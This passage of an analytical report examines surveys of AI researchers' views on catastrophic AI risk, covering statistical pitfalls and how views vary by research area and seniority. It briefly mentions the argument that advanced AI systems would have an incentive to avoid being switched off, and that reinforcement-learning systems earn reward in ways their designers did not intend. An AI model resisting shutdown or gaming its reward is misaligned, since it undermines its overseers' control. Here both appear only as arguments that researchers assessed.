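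| Group | Answer below 5% | Answer 5% | Answer 10% or more | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 20 | 31 | 5% |
| B | 31 | 20 | 49 | 5% |
| C | 29 | 20 | 51 | 10% |

Groups B and C are nearly identical. In B, 51 people answer 5% or less, and in C, 49 do. This difference of two people makes C's median twice B's. Groups A and B have the same median, although 18 more people in B than in A give a probability of at least 10%.

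In the 2023 answers to the extinction question, the medians exaggerate one difference between versions and hide another. The version about losing control had twice the median of the general version, but the share of respondents giving at least 10% differed by 4 points, which is within the margin of about 5. The version with the 100-year limit had the same median as the general one, but the share giving at least 10% was 6 points lower, at 41%, which chance could not easily explain. AI Impacts gives means of 16.2% for the general version, 19.4% for loss of control and 14.4% with the time limit, so the contrast between the first two is much smaller in the means than in the medians.

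The share of a group above a fixed threshold is easier to interpret than a median if the group's size is known. For the extinction question, however, Grace and colleagues report regional results only as medians, so the size of any gap is uncertain. Their table of risk views by seniority gives shares but not group sizes. Its groups also overlap, since everyone with 10,000 citations also has 1,000, so the formula for two separate groups does not apply.

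### Many comparisons and preregistration

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when no real difference exists. Across twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 2023 ESPAI had the long-run impact question and three versions of the extinction question. Four regions make six pairs, so comparing regions on these four questions alone allows 24 tests. Tests on the same respondents are not independent, which changes the exact figure but does not remove the problem.

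One remedy is Holm's correction, which uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 5% divided by 20 to count as significant, the next below 5% divided by 19, and so on. Once a result fails, neither it nor any result with a larger p-value counts as significant.

Correcting for the number of tests can greatly change which results count as significant. Grace and colleagues list 39 tests of whether forecasts of AI milestones changed between 2022 and 2023. Thirteen have p-values below 5%, while about two would be expected by chance. The paper reports no correction for the number of tests, and under Holm's correction only the shift to an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence would remain significant. All 13 changes were toward earlier dates, so forecasts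 probably did move earlier in general, but the evidence for most of the individual shifts is weak.

Researchers who preregister a study put a dated plan on record before analysing the data, so they cannot pick a comparison because it gave a striking result and then present it as the one they had planned all along. Readers can also compare the published analysis with the plan. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports the 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) disclose that they combined forecasts using a different method from the one they had planned, and they report the planned method's results as a check.

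Grace and colleagues preregistered the 2023 ESPAI and its analysis. This makes selective reporting of the planned analyses less likely, but the paper does not mark which breakdowns by group were in the plan. A planned comparison can still show a difference by chance, especially if it is one of many, and preregistration does not make estimates from small groups more precise. It also does not cover new comparisons that other people run on the public dataset.

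A difference between groups is often stronger evidence when it recurs across surveys. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. A chance result would be unlikely to recur in the same direction three times.

### Confounding

A gap between groups that is too large to be due to chance may still not be caused by the trait that defines the groups. Region, research area and career stage are probably correlated. In regions where the field has grown quickly, many researchers will have started recently, often in the areas that were growing at the time. A comparison of regions is then confounded, because it is partly a comparison of career stages and research areas.

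In the invented survey below, the figures show how many people give extinction a probability of at least 10%.

| Career stage | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 160 of 320 (50%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Senior | 24 of 80 (30%) | 126 of 420 (30%) |
| All | 184 of 400 (46%) | 216 of 600 (36%) |

Overall, Region A is 10 points higher, well above the margin of 6. But junior researchers give the same answers in both regions, and so do senior researchers. The gap arises only because 80% of Region A's respondents are junior, compared with 30% of Region B's. Someone who saw only the bottom row might wrongly attribute the gap to the spread of ideas about AI risk in Region A. Confounding can also hide a gap if one region's researchers are more concerned at each career stage, but more of its respondents are from the less concerned stage.

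Comparing researchers who are alike in other respects means using smaller groups, which increases the margin of error. The margin of error on the difference between the two senior groups is 11 points because one of them has only 80 people. Splitting the 2,704 people who answered the long-run impact question in 2023 into four regions, four research areas and four career stages would leave 64 groups of about 42 people each, with a margin of 21 points on the difference between any two.

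### The search for a joint regression

Regression avoids some of this loss by using all the respondents at once. If p is the probability that a person gives extinction at least a 10% chance, a simple model is:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × region + c × area + d × seniority

Here b measures the difference between regions among people with the same research area and seniority. In practice, each region or area beyond the first needs its own term. The model assumes that region has the same effect at every career stage, unless it includes terms that let the effect vary.

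No published analysis of the ESPAI or the 2019 survey uses all three predictors in such a model of the probability of catastrophe. The closest analyses predict the timing of HLMI instead.

In the supplement to the 2016 ESPAI paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) regressed the logarithm of the expected number of years until HLMI on region of undergraduate study, years since starting a PhD, citations, gender and question wording. With the other variables held constant, respondents who had studied in North America expected a wait nearly three times as long as those who had studied in Asia. The coefficient for this difference was five times its standard error, while the coefficients for seniority and citations were smaller than their standard errors. Differences in seniority therefore do not explain the regional gap in timing, but differences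 in research area might, because the regression did not include research area.

The 2019 survey came closer to covering all three predictors. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to data from 289 respondents, using region, years since a first degree, citations, type of workplace, conference and familiarity with AI safety as predictors. The coefficient for having studied in Asia rather than North America was −0.47 in a model with only demographic traits and −0.50 in the full model, so the added traits do not seem to account for the gap. The standard error was 0.23 in both models. The team warns that none of its significant results would survive Holm's correction, perhaps because the models have too many terms for so few people.

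Conference is the only indicator of research area in this model, and its coefficients are nearly useless. Their standard errors are about 1.2, five times the standard error for Asia. Only 10 of the 296 people in the forecasting sample had published at both of the survey's conferences. Publishing at one therefore almost always meant not publishing at the other, and the model could not separate the two effects. The same could happen with region and seniority if nearly all the respondents from one region were junior.

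Zhang and colleagues included respondents' views on the long-run impact of HLMI in the full model as a predictor of timing, and the coefficient was close to zero. When they analysed the impact answers as an outcome, they compared them only between the two definitions of HLMI and between the two survey years, not by region or career stage.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper on the 2019 survey, breaks down some attitudes by the regions where respondents studied as undergraduates and where they work. Its questions cover which problems companies and governments should manage, whom respondents trust and how much priority safety research deserves. Someone can want more safety research while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely, so a regression on those answers would not show who expects one.

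The public data from the 2023 ESPAI may allow a better attempt at a joint regression of risk views on research area, seniority and region. The survey asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest and for how long, and the team knew where most of them had studied. But the regression would be hard to interpret if risk views influence which research area people choose. Suppose people educated in one region are more worried, and many of them move into AI safety as a result. Comparing only people within the same research area would then remove part of a real regional difference.

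## Research area and risk views

Several explanations of the disagreement most clearly predict differences between research areas, but neither Grace and colleagues' paper on the ESPAI nor the published results of the NLP Metasurvey break risk views down by area. The available studies group researchers by where they publish, the area they work in, or the expert community they belong to. The same person can be classified differently under each grouping. For example, someone who builds translation systems might publish at NeurIPS, describe the work as deep learning, and enter a forecasting tournament as an AI expert.

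### Publication venue

Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors at the two original ESPAI conferences and authors at the four venues added in 2023. They compared when each group expected 38 milestones, from folding laundry to HLMI, to have a 50% chance of being feasible. For 35 of the milestones, the difference was less than seven months. The exceptions were telephone banking (1.3 years), outplaying professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years) and the automation of every occupation (6.3 years). The last gap is small for an event that respondents as a whole placed 93 years away.

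None of the 38 milestones concerns risk, and researchers who agree on when machines will reach them may still disagree about whether HLMI would be a disaster. The milestone table therefore can't rule out a large gap in risk views between NeurIPS and ICML authors and authors from the venues added in 2023. The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, when the survey added those venues. If the views of NeurIPS and ICML authors, who made up 58% of the 2023 sample, had not changed, the share among authors from the added venues would have to be about 24%, because 0.58 × 48 + 0.42 × 24 is roughly 38. That 24-point gap would be surprising, since the two groups' HLMI forecasts differ by three months. Comparing their answers to the risk question in the survey data could rule it out, with a margin of error of only about 4 points.

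Venue is also an imprecise measure of research area. NeurIPS and ICML publish work on vision, language, robotics and theory, as do AAAI and IJCAI. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 529 had published at both an original venue and an added one. Researchers from the original and added venues could give nearly identical answers even if vision researchers and theorists disagreed sharply. The ESPAI does not recruit from specialist conferences in vision or language, where such a difference would be easier to see.

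### Areas of work in the ESPAI

Grace and colleagues use respondents' answers about their main area of AI to study how fast that area has progressed. They break down risk views by prior thought, type of workplace, region and seniority, but not by area.

The anonymised 2023 data are public, so anyone could make the missing comparison between areas if the released file includes the question about area. If respondents fell evenly into ten areas, about 270 people in each would have answered the long-run impact question. The margin of error for the difference between two areas would then be about 8 points on that question and about 12 points on the general version of the extinction question. Real areas vary in size, so comparisons involving small ones would be less precise.

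A post on the Effective Altruism Forum breaks down the 2022 round by research area. It compares how many people in each area gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome of HLMI, and to a bad outcome from humans failing to control AI. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) used this breakdown alongside a set of interviews. Gates did not check the post's figures independently, and wrote that the analyses by field "were chaotic and should not be trusted".

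This is unsurprising given the size of the 2022 survey. Only 149 people answered the general version of the extinction question that year, and 162 answered the version about losing control. If either group had been split equally among ten research areas, each area would have had about 15 people, and the margin of error on the difference between any two areas would have been about 35 percentage points.

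### The Gates interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 were selected at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five came from outside recommendations. The invitation did not mention AI safety. Very few of the people contacted agreed to take part, so the interviewees may differ from the rest.

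Gates presented interviewees with two arguments. The first, the alignment problem, is that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, a case of instrumental convergence, is that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Interviewees said whether they found each argument valid, which is different from estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Someone can agree that a badly specified goal would be dangerous and still expect engineers to fix the problem in time.

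Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point in the conversation. The analysis counts all of them as accepting it, including those who also raised objections.

Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the transcripts, had two sets of labels for research area, one from interviewees' own descriptions of their work and the other from their websites and Google Scholar profiles. The two sets often differed, and in one case the difference reversed the result.

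| Area | Accepted the alignment argument, by interview label | Accepted the alignment argument, by website label |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Under half | Under half |
| NLP | Under half | Under half |
| Deep learning | Under half | 65% of 26 people |
| Safety and related areas | Over 60% | Over 80% |

Deep learning researchers leaned sceptical when classified by their own descriptions and leaned accepting when classified by their online profiles, but neither result is strong evidence. By the website labels, 17 of the 26 deep learning researchers (65%) accepted the argument, compared with 38 of the other 69 interviewees (55%). This 10-point gap is well within the 22-point margin of error. Some groups were far smaller. By the interview labels, only two people worked on long-term AI safety, so the fact that both accepted the argument is almost no evidence about the field's views.

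The analysts preferred the website labels, partly because under those labels, areas that tended to accept one of the two arguments also tended to accept the other. This check is sensible because both arguments concern the same kind of danger. But it favours whichever set of labels makes the areas look more consistent, and with groups this small, some of that consistency could be luck.

A few other areas stood out under one set of labels. More than 60% of people who described their work as reinforcement learning, robotics or interpretability accepted the alignment argument. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward, and interpretability is the study of how AI systems reach their outputs. By the website labels, more than 80% of people working on inference accepted the argument, but fewer than half of those in mathematics or theory did.

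Gates, who was deciding which researchers to approach about alignment work, concluded that those in inference and reinforcement learning were more sympathetic to the arguments and those in optimisation and computer vision were less interested. The results for NLP, theory and near-term safety were more complicated. Acceptance rates in vision and NLP were low under both sets of labels, which makes these the most stable results.

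The interviews also provide some evidence on the timelines explanation. Gates asked when AI might become capable enough to replace all current human jobs. When the analysts reduced each person's answers to one, 19 of 93 people expected this within 50 years, and none of the 19 worked in NLP under either set of labels. This would fit a link between later timelines and less acceptance of the arguments, but it could easily be chance. If a fifth of all researchers expect such systems within 50 years, a random group of ten will include none of them about one time in ten. Computer vision researchers were also somewhat more likely than others to say that such systems would never arrive.

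Differences between research areas could also come from where people work. Interviewees at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Gates did not correct this result for multiple comparisons, but it is more precise than any of the interview results on research area. If vision researchers in the sample worked at lower-ranked universities on average, that could explain some of their apparent scepticism.

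### Subfields within NLP

The NLP Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), recorded research area in more detail than any of the other sources. It listed 22 subfields, and respondents could choose every one that fit their work from the previous three years. The largest were machine learning for NLP (129 people), interpretability and model analysis (101), and NLP applications (96), while 43 people chose ethics and 20 chose speech.

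The paper does not report how each subfield answered the statement about an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. It correlates respondents' answers with traits such as location, gender, type of employer and career stage, but not with subfield. None of the traits it covers strongly predicts any answer. The largest correlation in either direction is 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in ranked answers. Michael and colleagues infer that opinions vary more within demographic groups than between them. Subfield could be an exception, since people choose it partly because of their beliefs.

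In a breakdown by subfield, the groups would overlap heavily because the 317 people who answered the question chose about four subfields each. One could compare the 43 people who chose ethics with everyone who did not, but the margin of error would be at least 15 points. If 36% of the others agreed with the statement, the ethics researchers would clearly differ only if more than about 51% or fewer than about 21% of them agreed.

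The survey is more informative about what researchers think of the field's methods. Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds groups of answers that tend to vary together. In one group, the belief that a catastrophe is plausible went with the beliefs that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value and that most work on explaining models is on the wrong track. They call this pattern "deep learning pessimism". It accounts for only 5.2% of the variation in the data, so it describes a tendency rather than a distinct group of researchers. Still, it suggests that some NLP researchers who take catastrophe seriously are critical of current methods.

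These results can't be combined with the ESPAI to compare NLP and machine learning researchers, because these respondents said whether they agreed that an outcome was plausible, while ESPAI respondents estimated a probability.

### Expert communities

Larger differences appear between groups defined by expertise or track record. Grace and colleagues summarise the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, run by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They included 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general.

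| Group | Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which resamples the answers many times to measure how much the median changes. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but its interval is so wide that the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The results do not reliably distinguish the three groups of specialists, so they do not show that people who study existential risk give higher estimates than AI experts do.

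Superforecasters qualified through their record of accurate predictions, whatever they knew about AI, while the other participants qualified through expertise in their subject. The gap between superforecasters and AI experts could therefore reflect forecasting skill, knowledge of AI, or caution about assigning high probabilities to events that have never happened. General existential risk experts may have chosen to study catastrophes because they were already worried about them. All the participants agreed to join a tournament about such dangers, so the AI experts may not be typical of people who publish on AI.

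In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom also surveyed several communities, sending a short questionnaire to four groups of experts. Taken together, the respondents saw about a one in three chance that the development of superintelligent AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This figure includes outcomes that are bad but fall short of extinction, so it is not an estimate of extinction risk. It also depends on how many people in each group replied. For example, if one group averages 10% and another 40%, the pooled average is 25% when both send equal numbers of replies, but 32.5% when the second group sends three times as many.

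The most recent comparison of this kind, Field's 2025 survey, separates AI safety researchers from academics and industry staff. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and 1.29 and 2.93 on the statement that people can always turn off AIs that misbehave. Safety researchers were more inclined to agree that existing machine learning methods can produce AI better at science than the best humans (3.57 against 2.40).

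All nine of the safety group's reported averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people in it answered. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap on whether the risks are overstated, which is more than three standard errors, assuming that answers varied as much within each group as in the whole sample. Recruitment is a better explanation, because most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, the programme with which Field was affiliated. They had applied to work on reducing the risks of AI, and may have influenced one another once there. The comparison shows that members of this programme differed from academics who publish on machine learning, but not that safety researchers elsewhere differ from those academics by the same amount.

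### Exposure to the arguments

The gap in Field's survey is consistent with the exposure explanation, but technical knowledge, interest or career choice could also produce it.

The tournament is a slightly better test, because general existential risk experts should know the arguments more thoroughly than most AI authors. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 4.75%. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years was 5%. The ESPAI question covers more outcomes and a longer period, which should raise the answers somewhat, and the two surveys used different procedures. Even so, if exposure to the arguments had a large effect, the experts' median should have been well above the AI authors' median, but it was slightly lower.

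Everyone in the Gates interviews heard the same two arguments, so if vision and NLP researchers really are less likely to accept them, a complete lack of exposure can't be the reason. Interviewees who had already heard of AI alignment were only a little more likely to accept the alignment argument, and 30 of the 55 people who accepted it had not heard of AI alignment before.

Exposure may still matter. Gates recontacted 86 of the interviewees five to six months later, and 51% of the 82 who replied said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The follow-up question did not distinguish between becoming more worried and becoming less worried. An hour of conversation may also be too short to make up for years in a specialty where nobody discusses the subject. To find out whether exposure narrows the gaps between areas, an interviewer would need to record people's views before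 and after presenting the arguments.

### Knowledge of the technology

LeCun's version of the technical-knowledge explanation predicts less concern in robotics and computer vision than in NLP. In the interviews, vision researchers were sceptical of the alignment argument, but so were NLP researchers, and most people who described their work as robotics accepted it. These results give the prediction little support, though the groups are too small to refute it.

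In the tournament, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks. The difference is well within the uncertainty, but it gives no sign that knowing more about AI makes people less worried about it.

Technical knowledge might also make researchers more or less receptive to the alignment argument, depending on what they know. Reinforcement learning researchers often see systems earn a high reward by doing something their designers did not want, which may make the argument sound familiar. A vision researcher whose system only labels images has less reason to think of AI as pursuing goals. This would explain the higher acceptance in reinforcement learning, though the reason could also be that the arguments circulate more widely there.

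Interviewees' objections were mostly predictions about engineering. Some expected researchers to solve alignment problems in the normal course of development. Others thought that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release, or that designers would choose goals that did not cause the problem. Sceptics therefore present their doubts as technical judgments, as LeCun does. A list of objections can't show whether greater expertise produced those judgments.

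### Attention to different harms

If the priorities explanation is right, researchers who work on fairness, privacy or bias should think extinction about as likely as their colleagues do. The interviews provide weak evidence that such researchers are not especially dismissive. More than 80% of the people whom the website labels placed in safety and related areas accepted the alignment argument. That category included fairness, privacy and ethics, but also robustness, security and long-term AI safety, so the fairness researchers could have been much more sceptical than the category as a whole.

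Seventeen interviewees described a difference in priorities, saying that they were more concerned about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goals. Eleven said that advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks facing humanity. This second view fits an explanation based on priorities less well, because it is a judgment about the size of the danger as well as about which danger deserves attention.

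The 43 ethics researchers in the NLP Metasurvey are closer to the people the explanation describes, but answers to the statement they responded to depend on how people interpret it as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. Michael and colleagues report that some respondents dismissed the idea that AI could cause a nuclear war because nobody would give it control of the weapons. Others imagined an AI system that supplied one minor warning signal and made a mistake during a tense standoff. Some objected to the phrase AI "decisions" because people choose the data, design and use of every system. An ethics researcher could reject the statement for that reason and still consider a catastrophe fairly likely. Testing the explanation would require asking the same ethics researchers to estimate the probability of extinction and name the harm that worries them most.

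## Seniority and risk views

The 2023 ESPAI has a published breakdown of risk views by seniority, but not by research area. Grace and colleagues report how many respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI a probability of at least 5%, using three measures of seniority: citations, the year of starting a PhD and years in the current field.

| Group | Gave "extremely bad" at least 5% |
|---|---|
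| All participants | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started a PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in the field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in the field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in the field | 48.0% |

The team concludes that seniority had "little effect" on this assessment. This fairly describes the rows for citations and PhD year, where no group is more than five points from the overall figure. It fits years in the field less well, since the share falls in each more experienced group and ends almost ten points below the overall figure.

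The difference in opinion may still be small. About a fifth of all respondents answered at least 5% but under 10%, so the ten-point gap could come entirely from experienced researchers answering 2% or 3% where newer ones answer 5%. Nearly half of the most experienced researchers also put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more.

### Is the decline real?

The groups in the table are nested, so neighbouring rows look alike partly because they contain many of the same people. The table therefore understates the difference between new and experienced researchers.

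The missing group sizes can be roughly estimated. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half of respondents belong in the row for five or more years. If that half averages 54.4% and all respondents average 57.8%, the newer half must average 61.2%. If half of those with at least five years' experience have at least ten, and a third of those with at least ten have at least twenty, the shares for these nested groups imply the shares for separate groups below.

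| Years in the field | Implied share | People, if the table covers 330 | People, if it covers 2,704 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 61% | 165 | 1,352 |
| 5 to 9 | 57% | 82 | 676 |
| 10 to 19 | 53% | 55 | 451 |
| 20 or more | 48% | 28 | 225 |

On these assumptions, the share falls by 13 points from the newest group to the most experienced. If the table covers all 2,704 people who answered the long-run impact question, the margin of error on that difference is 7 points, so the decline is clear. If it covers only 330, the margin is 20 points, so chance could easily explain the decline.

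The smaller number is more likely. When the team compared HLMI forecasts by years in the field, it included only 208 of the 1,714 respondents who had forecast HLMI, or 12%. The same share of 2,704 would be about 330. AI Impacts probably asked only a random subset of respondents how long they had worked in the field. It asked about research area in the same set of questions, so a breakdown by area might include equally few people.

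A test for a steady trend is more sensitive than a comparison of the least and most experienced groups because it uses all four groups. With the shares above, the trend would become statistically significant at about 530 respondents, of whom about 45 would have 20 or more years of experience. A survey would need about 1,100 respondents, including about 90 in the most experienced group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real decline of this size. The published percentages can't be used to work out how many respondents there were, because 48.0% could be 12 people out of 25 or 120 out of 250.

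The rows for citations and PhD year probably rest on the 369 respondents whose details the team looked up. About 62% of all respondents forecast HLMI, which would be 228 of the 369, and the four citation groups in the team's comparison of HLMI forecasts add up to 229. If half of the 369 had 100 or more citations, the margin of error on that group's 62.3% would be about 7 points, so it would not differ clearly from the overall figure. The group with 10,000 citations must be much smaller.

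Anyone with the relevant columns could count the respondents in each group. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces Tom Adamczewski's open-source code for analysing the public data. The public file is more likely to include years in the field than citations or PhD year, because respondents reported their years in the field in the survey. The team took the other two from public sources, and an exact citation count could identify a respondent.

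### Seniority and the expected date of HLMI

Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of seniority on predicted HLMI dates, but the quarters they compared were small. These had 65, 36, 48 and 59 people when divided by years in the field, and 53, 56, 63 and 57 when divided by citations. The regional groups that differed significantly on the same question had 414 people or more. Groups about a ninth of that size have margins of error about three times as wide, so a gap by seniority would have to be much larger than the regional one to be statistically significant.

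Results for small groups also depend more on how analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must use judgement both in fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and in merging the curves into one. Grace and colleagues average the curves and enter "never" as 100 million years. In a group of 36, three people who answer "never" throughout would keep the combined probability from rising above 92% and delay the date at which it reaches 50%. In the full sample, they would make almost no difference.

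Earlier surveys had the same result. In the 2016 regression, neither seniority nor citations had a clear effect. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers with more years since their first degree expected HLMI slightly sooner, and those with more citations expected it slightly later. Neither coefficient was more than 1.2 times its standard error, and their opposite directions do not suggest a common effect of seniority. Three null results are better evidence than one, though each survey could have missed a modest difference.

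### Career stage in other surveys

In the NLP Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues report that 41% of the 327 respondents were faculty members or senior managers. No correlation between career stage and respondents' answers exceeded 0.25.

That limit still allows a large gap on the statement about a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. If 22% of senior researchers and 46% of the others agreed, the correlation would be about 0.25 and overall agreement would match the survey's 36%. The real gap could be anywhere between zero and those 24 points, or senior researchers could agree more often than the others. The margin of error for comparing the two groups is about 11 points, so the survey could detect a gap of 12 points. Michael and colleagues put a tool online that shows how answers relate to demographic traits. They also asked for the year of each respondent's first NLP publication, which would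 allow a comparison of professors who entered the field at different times.

The other surveys add little about how seniority relates to risk views. The 2016 and 2019 regressions concern only HLMI dates. The headline figures from the London survey and from the one Sandle reported in November 2026 combine researchers at all career stages.

### Age, cohort and influence

"Senior" can mean older, in the field since an earlier period, or more influential. The three measures in the ESPAI table capture these meanings to different degrees. PhD year mostly reflects age and generation. Citations reflect influence, which a young researcher can gain quickly in a fast-growing field. Years in the field reflect experience in one area, so a physicist who started a PhD in 2000 and moved into machine learning in 2019 is senior by PhD year but junior by years in the field.

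Different measures of seniority give different results for newcomers. By years in the field, the newest researchers are the most concerned. But respondents who started a PhD by 2018 were slightly more concerned than average, so those who started later, or never did a PhD, should be slightly less concerned than average. By the same reasoning, so should people with fewer than 100 citations. These inferences assume that the 369 people whose details the team looked up have the same average as the whole survey, and the differences are small. Still, they suggest that if concern really does decline with seniority, the decline has more to do with time spent in one area than with age or influence.

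A single survey can't show whether that decline comes from experience or generation, because everyone with 20 years in the field in 2023 had entered it by 2003. Those researchers started long before neural networks dominated AI, and many will have seen confident predictions about human-level machines fail. They may have been sceptical from the start or become sceptical over time.

Repeating the survey helps, but only partly, because the three quantities involved are tied together:

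survey year = year of entry + years in the field

Suppose that researchers who entered the field by 2003 were less concerned in 2023 than in 2016. The change could be due to their seven additional years of experience, to events in that period such as the release of ChatGPT, or to both. To separate these effects, an analyst has to make an assumption about one of them, for example that news about AI affects every generation equally.

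Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. The combined date these 49 gave for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. By comparison, the date was 2058 for all the 2016 respondents and 2060 for researchers first contacted in 2019, who were asked about a somewhat less demanding definition. The larger shift among the matched researchers might mean that people push their forecasts back as they gain experience, but it was not statistically significant. The analysis of long-run impact pooled the matched researchers with the new respondents, so the published results do not show whether the matched researchers' fear of catastrophe changed.

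### Knowledge and interest

The technical-knowledge and interest explanations both predict less concern among senior researchers, and the ESPAI table weakly supports that prediction. The most senior group is below the overall average on all three measures of seniority, by 1.5 points for citations, 3.1 for PhD year and 9.8 for years in the field.

The citation figures do not fit either explanation well. Researchers with 10,000 citations include many of the people who know the technology best, and they have the largest reputations to protect. If either knowledge or reputation strongly reduced concern, this group should be less concerned than average, but its level of concern is almost exactly average. Researchers with 100 or more citations are, if anything, more concerned than average. The evidence is thin because the sample must include few people with 10,000 citations, and highly cited authors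 were less likely to respond.

Years in the field fit the explanations better, but the table gives no basis for choosing between Bengio's argument about self-image and LeCun's argument about knowledge.

Even if the whole reconstructed decline with seniority is real, years in the field explain less than 1% of the variation among researchers in whether they answer at least 5%. About 61% of the newest researchers do, compared with 48% of the most experienced. Timelines would not explain a real decline, because researchers at different career stages seem to expect HLMI at similar dates.

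### How accurate researchers' forecasts have been

If experienced researchers worry less about AI because they understand it better, they should also be better at predicting what it will be able to do. Enough time has passed to check some forecasts.

The clearest failure concerns mathematics. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human help. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance only at some point after 2047, the year by which it gave HLMI a 50% chance. As a group, respondents expected machines to do every human task better than people before they solved one of these problems, which makes little sense if solving one is a human task. Different people answered the two questions, so few individuals may have held both views.

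The forecast was no closer a year later. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a median estimate of about 2054 among more than 1,000 researchers in the 2024 ESPAI. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A person can expect an event around 2054 and still allow a small chance that it happens by 2026, so one early arrival does not prove a forecast wrong. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, and Todd, a writer on AI, found them in 18 months of predictions by several groups. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters on the same panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94%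 by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected AI to complete 80% of tasks that take a person three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. They were right, however, that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

Researchers' forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Zhang and colleagues checked the 2016 forecasts against events up to January 2022. Respondents had given AI a 50% chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, and Zhang and colleagues judged that it did so in March 2020. AI also beat top poker players two years earlier than forecast. But respondents had expected about four milestones to be reached by 2022 and only two were, a difference well within the uncertainty of the forecasts. They had also expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2020, and it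 still had not when the results were published in 2022.

The ESPAI's combined forecast date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. A 13-year drop in little more than a year suggests that respondents had not foreseen the progress made in that time.

Todd's comparison of groups is evidence that knowledge of AI helps people forecast its progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies came closest, with forecasts that were slightly too fast. This is evidence against the idea that understanding AI mainly means seeing its limits, though the forecasts were about what AI can do, not whether it will be dangerous. Company leaders have a financial interest in rapid progress, but their predictions were not far wrong, which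 is a reason not to dismiss them as advertising.

None of this shows whether senior researchers forecast better than junior ones. Todd scores AI researchers as one group, which includes doctoral students and professors. The ESPAI data could in principle provide the comparison. In 2023, each respondent forecast four tasks, and each task received about 250 forecasts. But if the team has citation counts for only 369 people, that leaves about 33 forecasts per task, or eight for each quarter of the citation range. An analyst would have to pool many tasks to get a usable result.

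Scoring the forecasts would be difficult too. ESPAI respondents estimate when a leading laboratory could achieve something within a year if it chose to, and laboratories do not announce what they could have done. Zhang and colleagues asked when each milestone would be achieved and made public, which is easier to check. They planned to score individual researchers as more milestones were reached, and to see whether the accurate ones had different expectations about HLMI. In their 2019 data, however, people who expected the milestones early did not tend to expect HLMI early. A senior researcher who forecast the milestones accurately might therefore have no special insight into when HLMI will arrive, and that accuracy would be even weaker evidence of insight into whether HLMI will end in catastrophe.

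## Region and risk views

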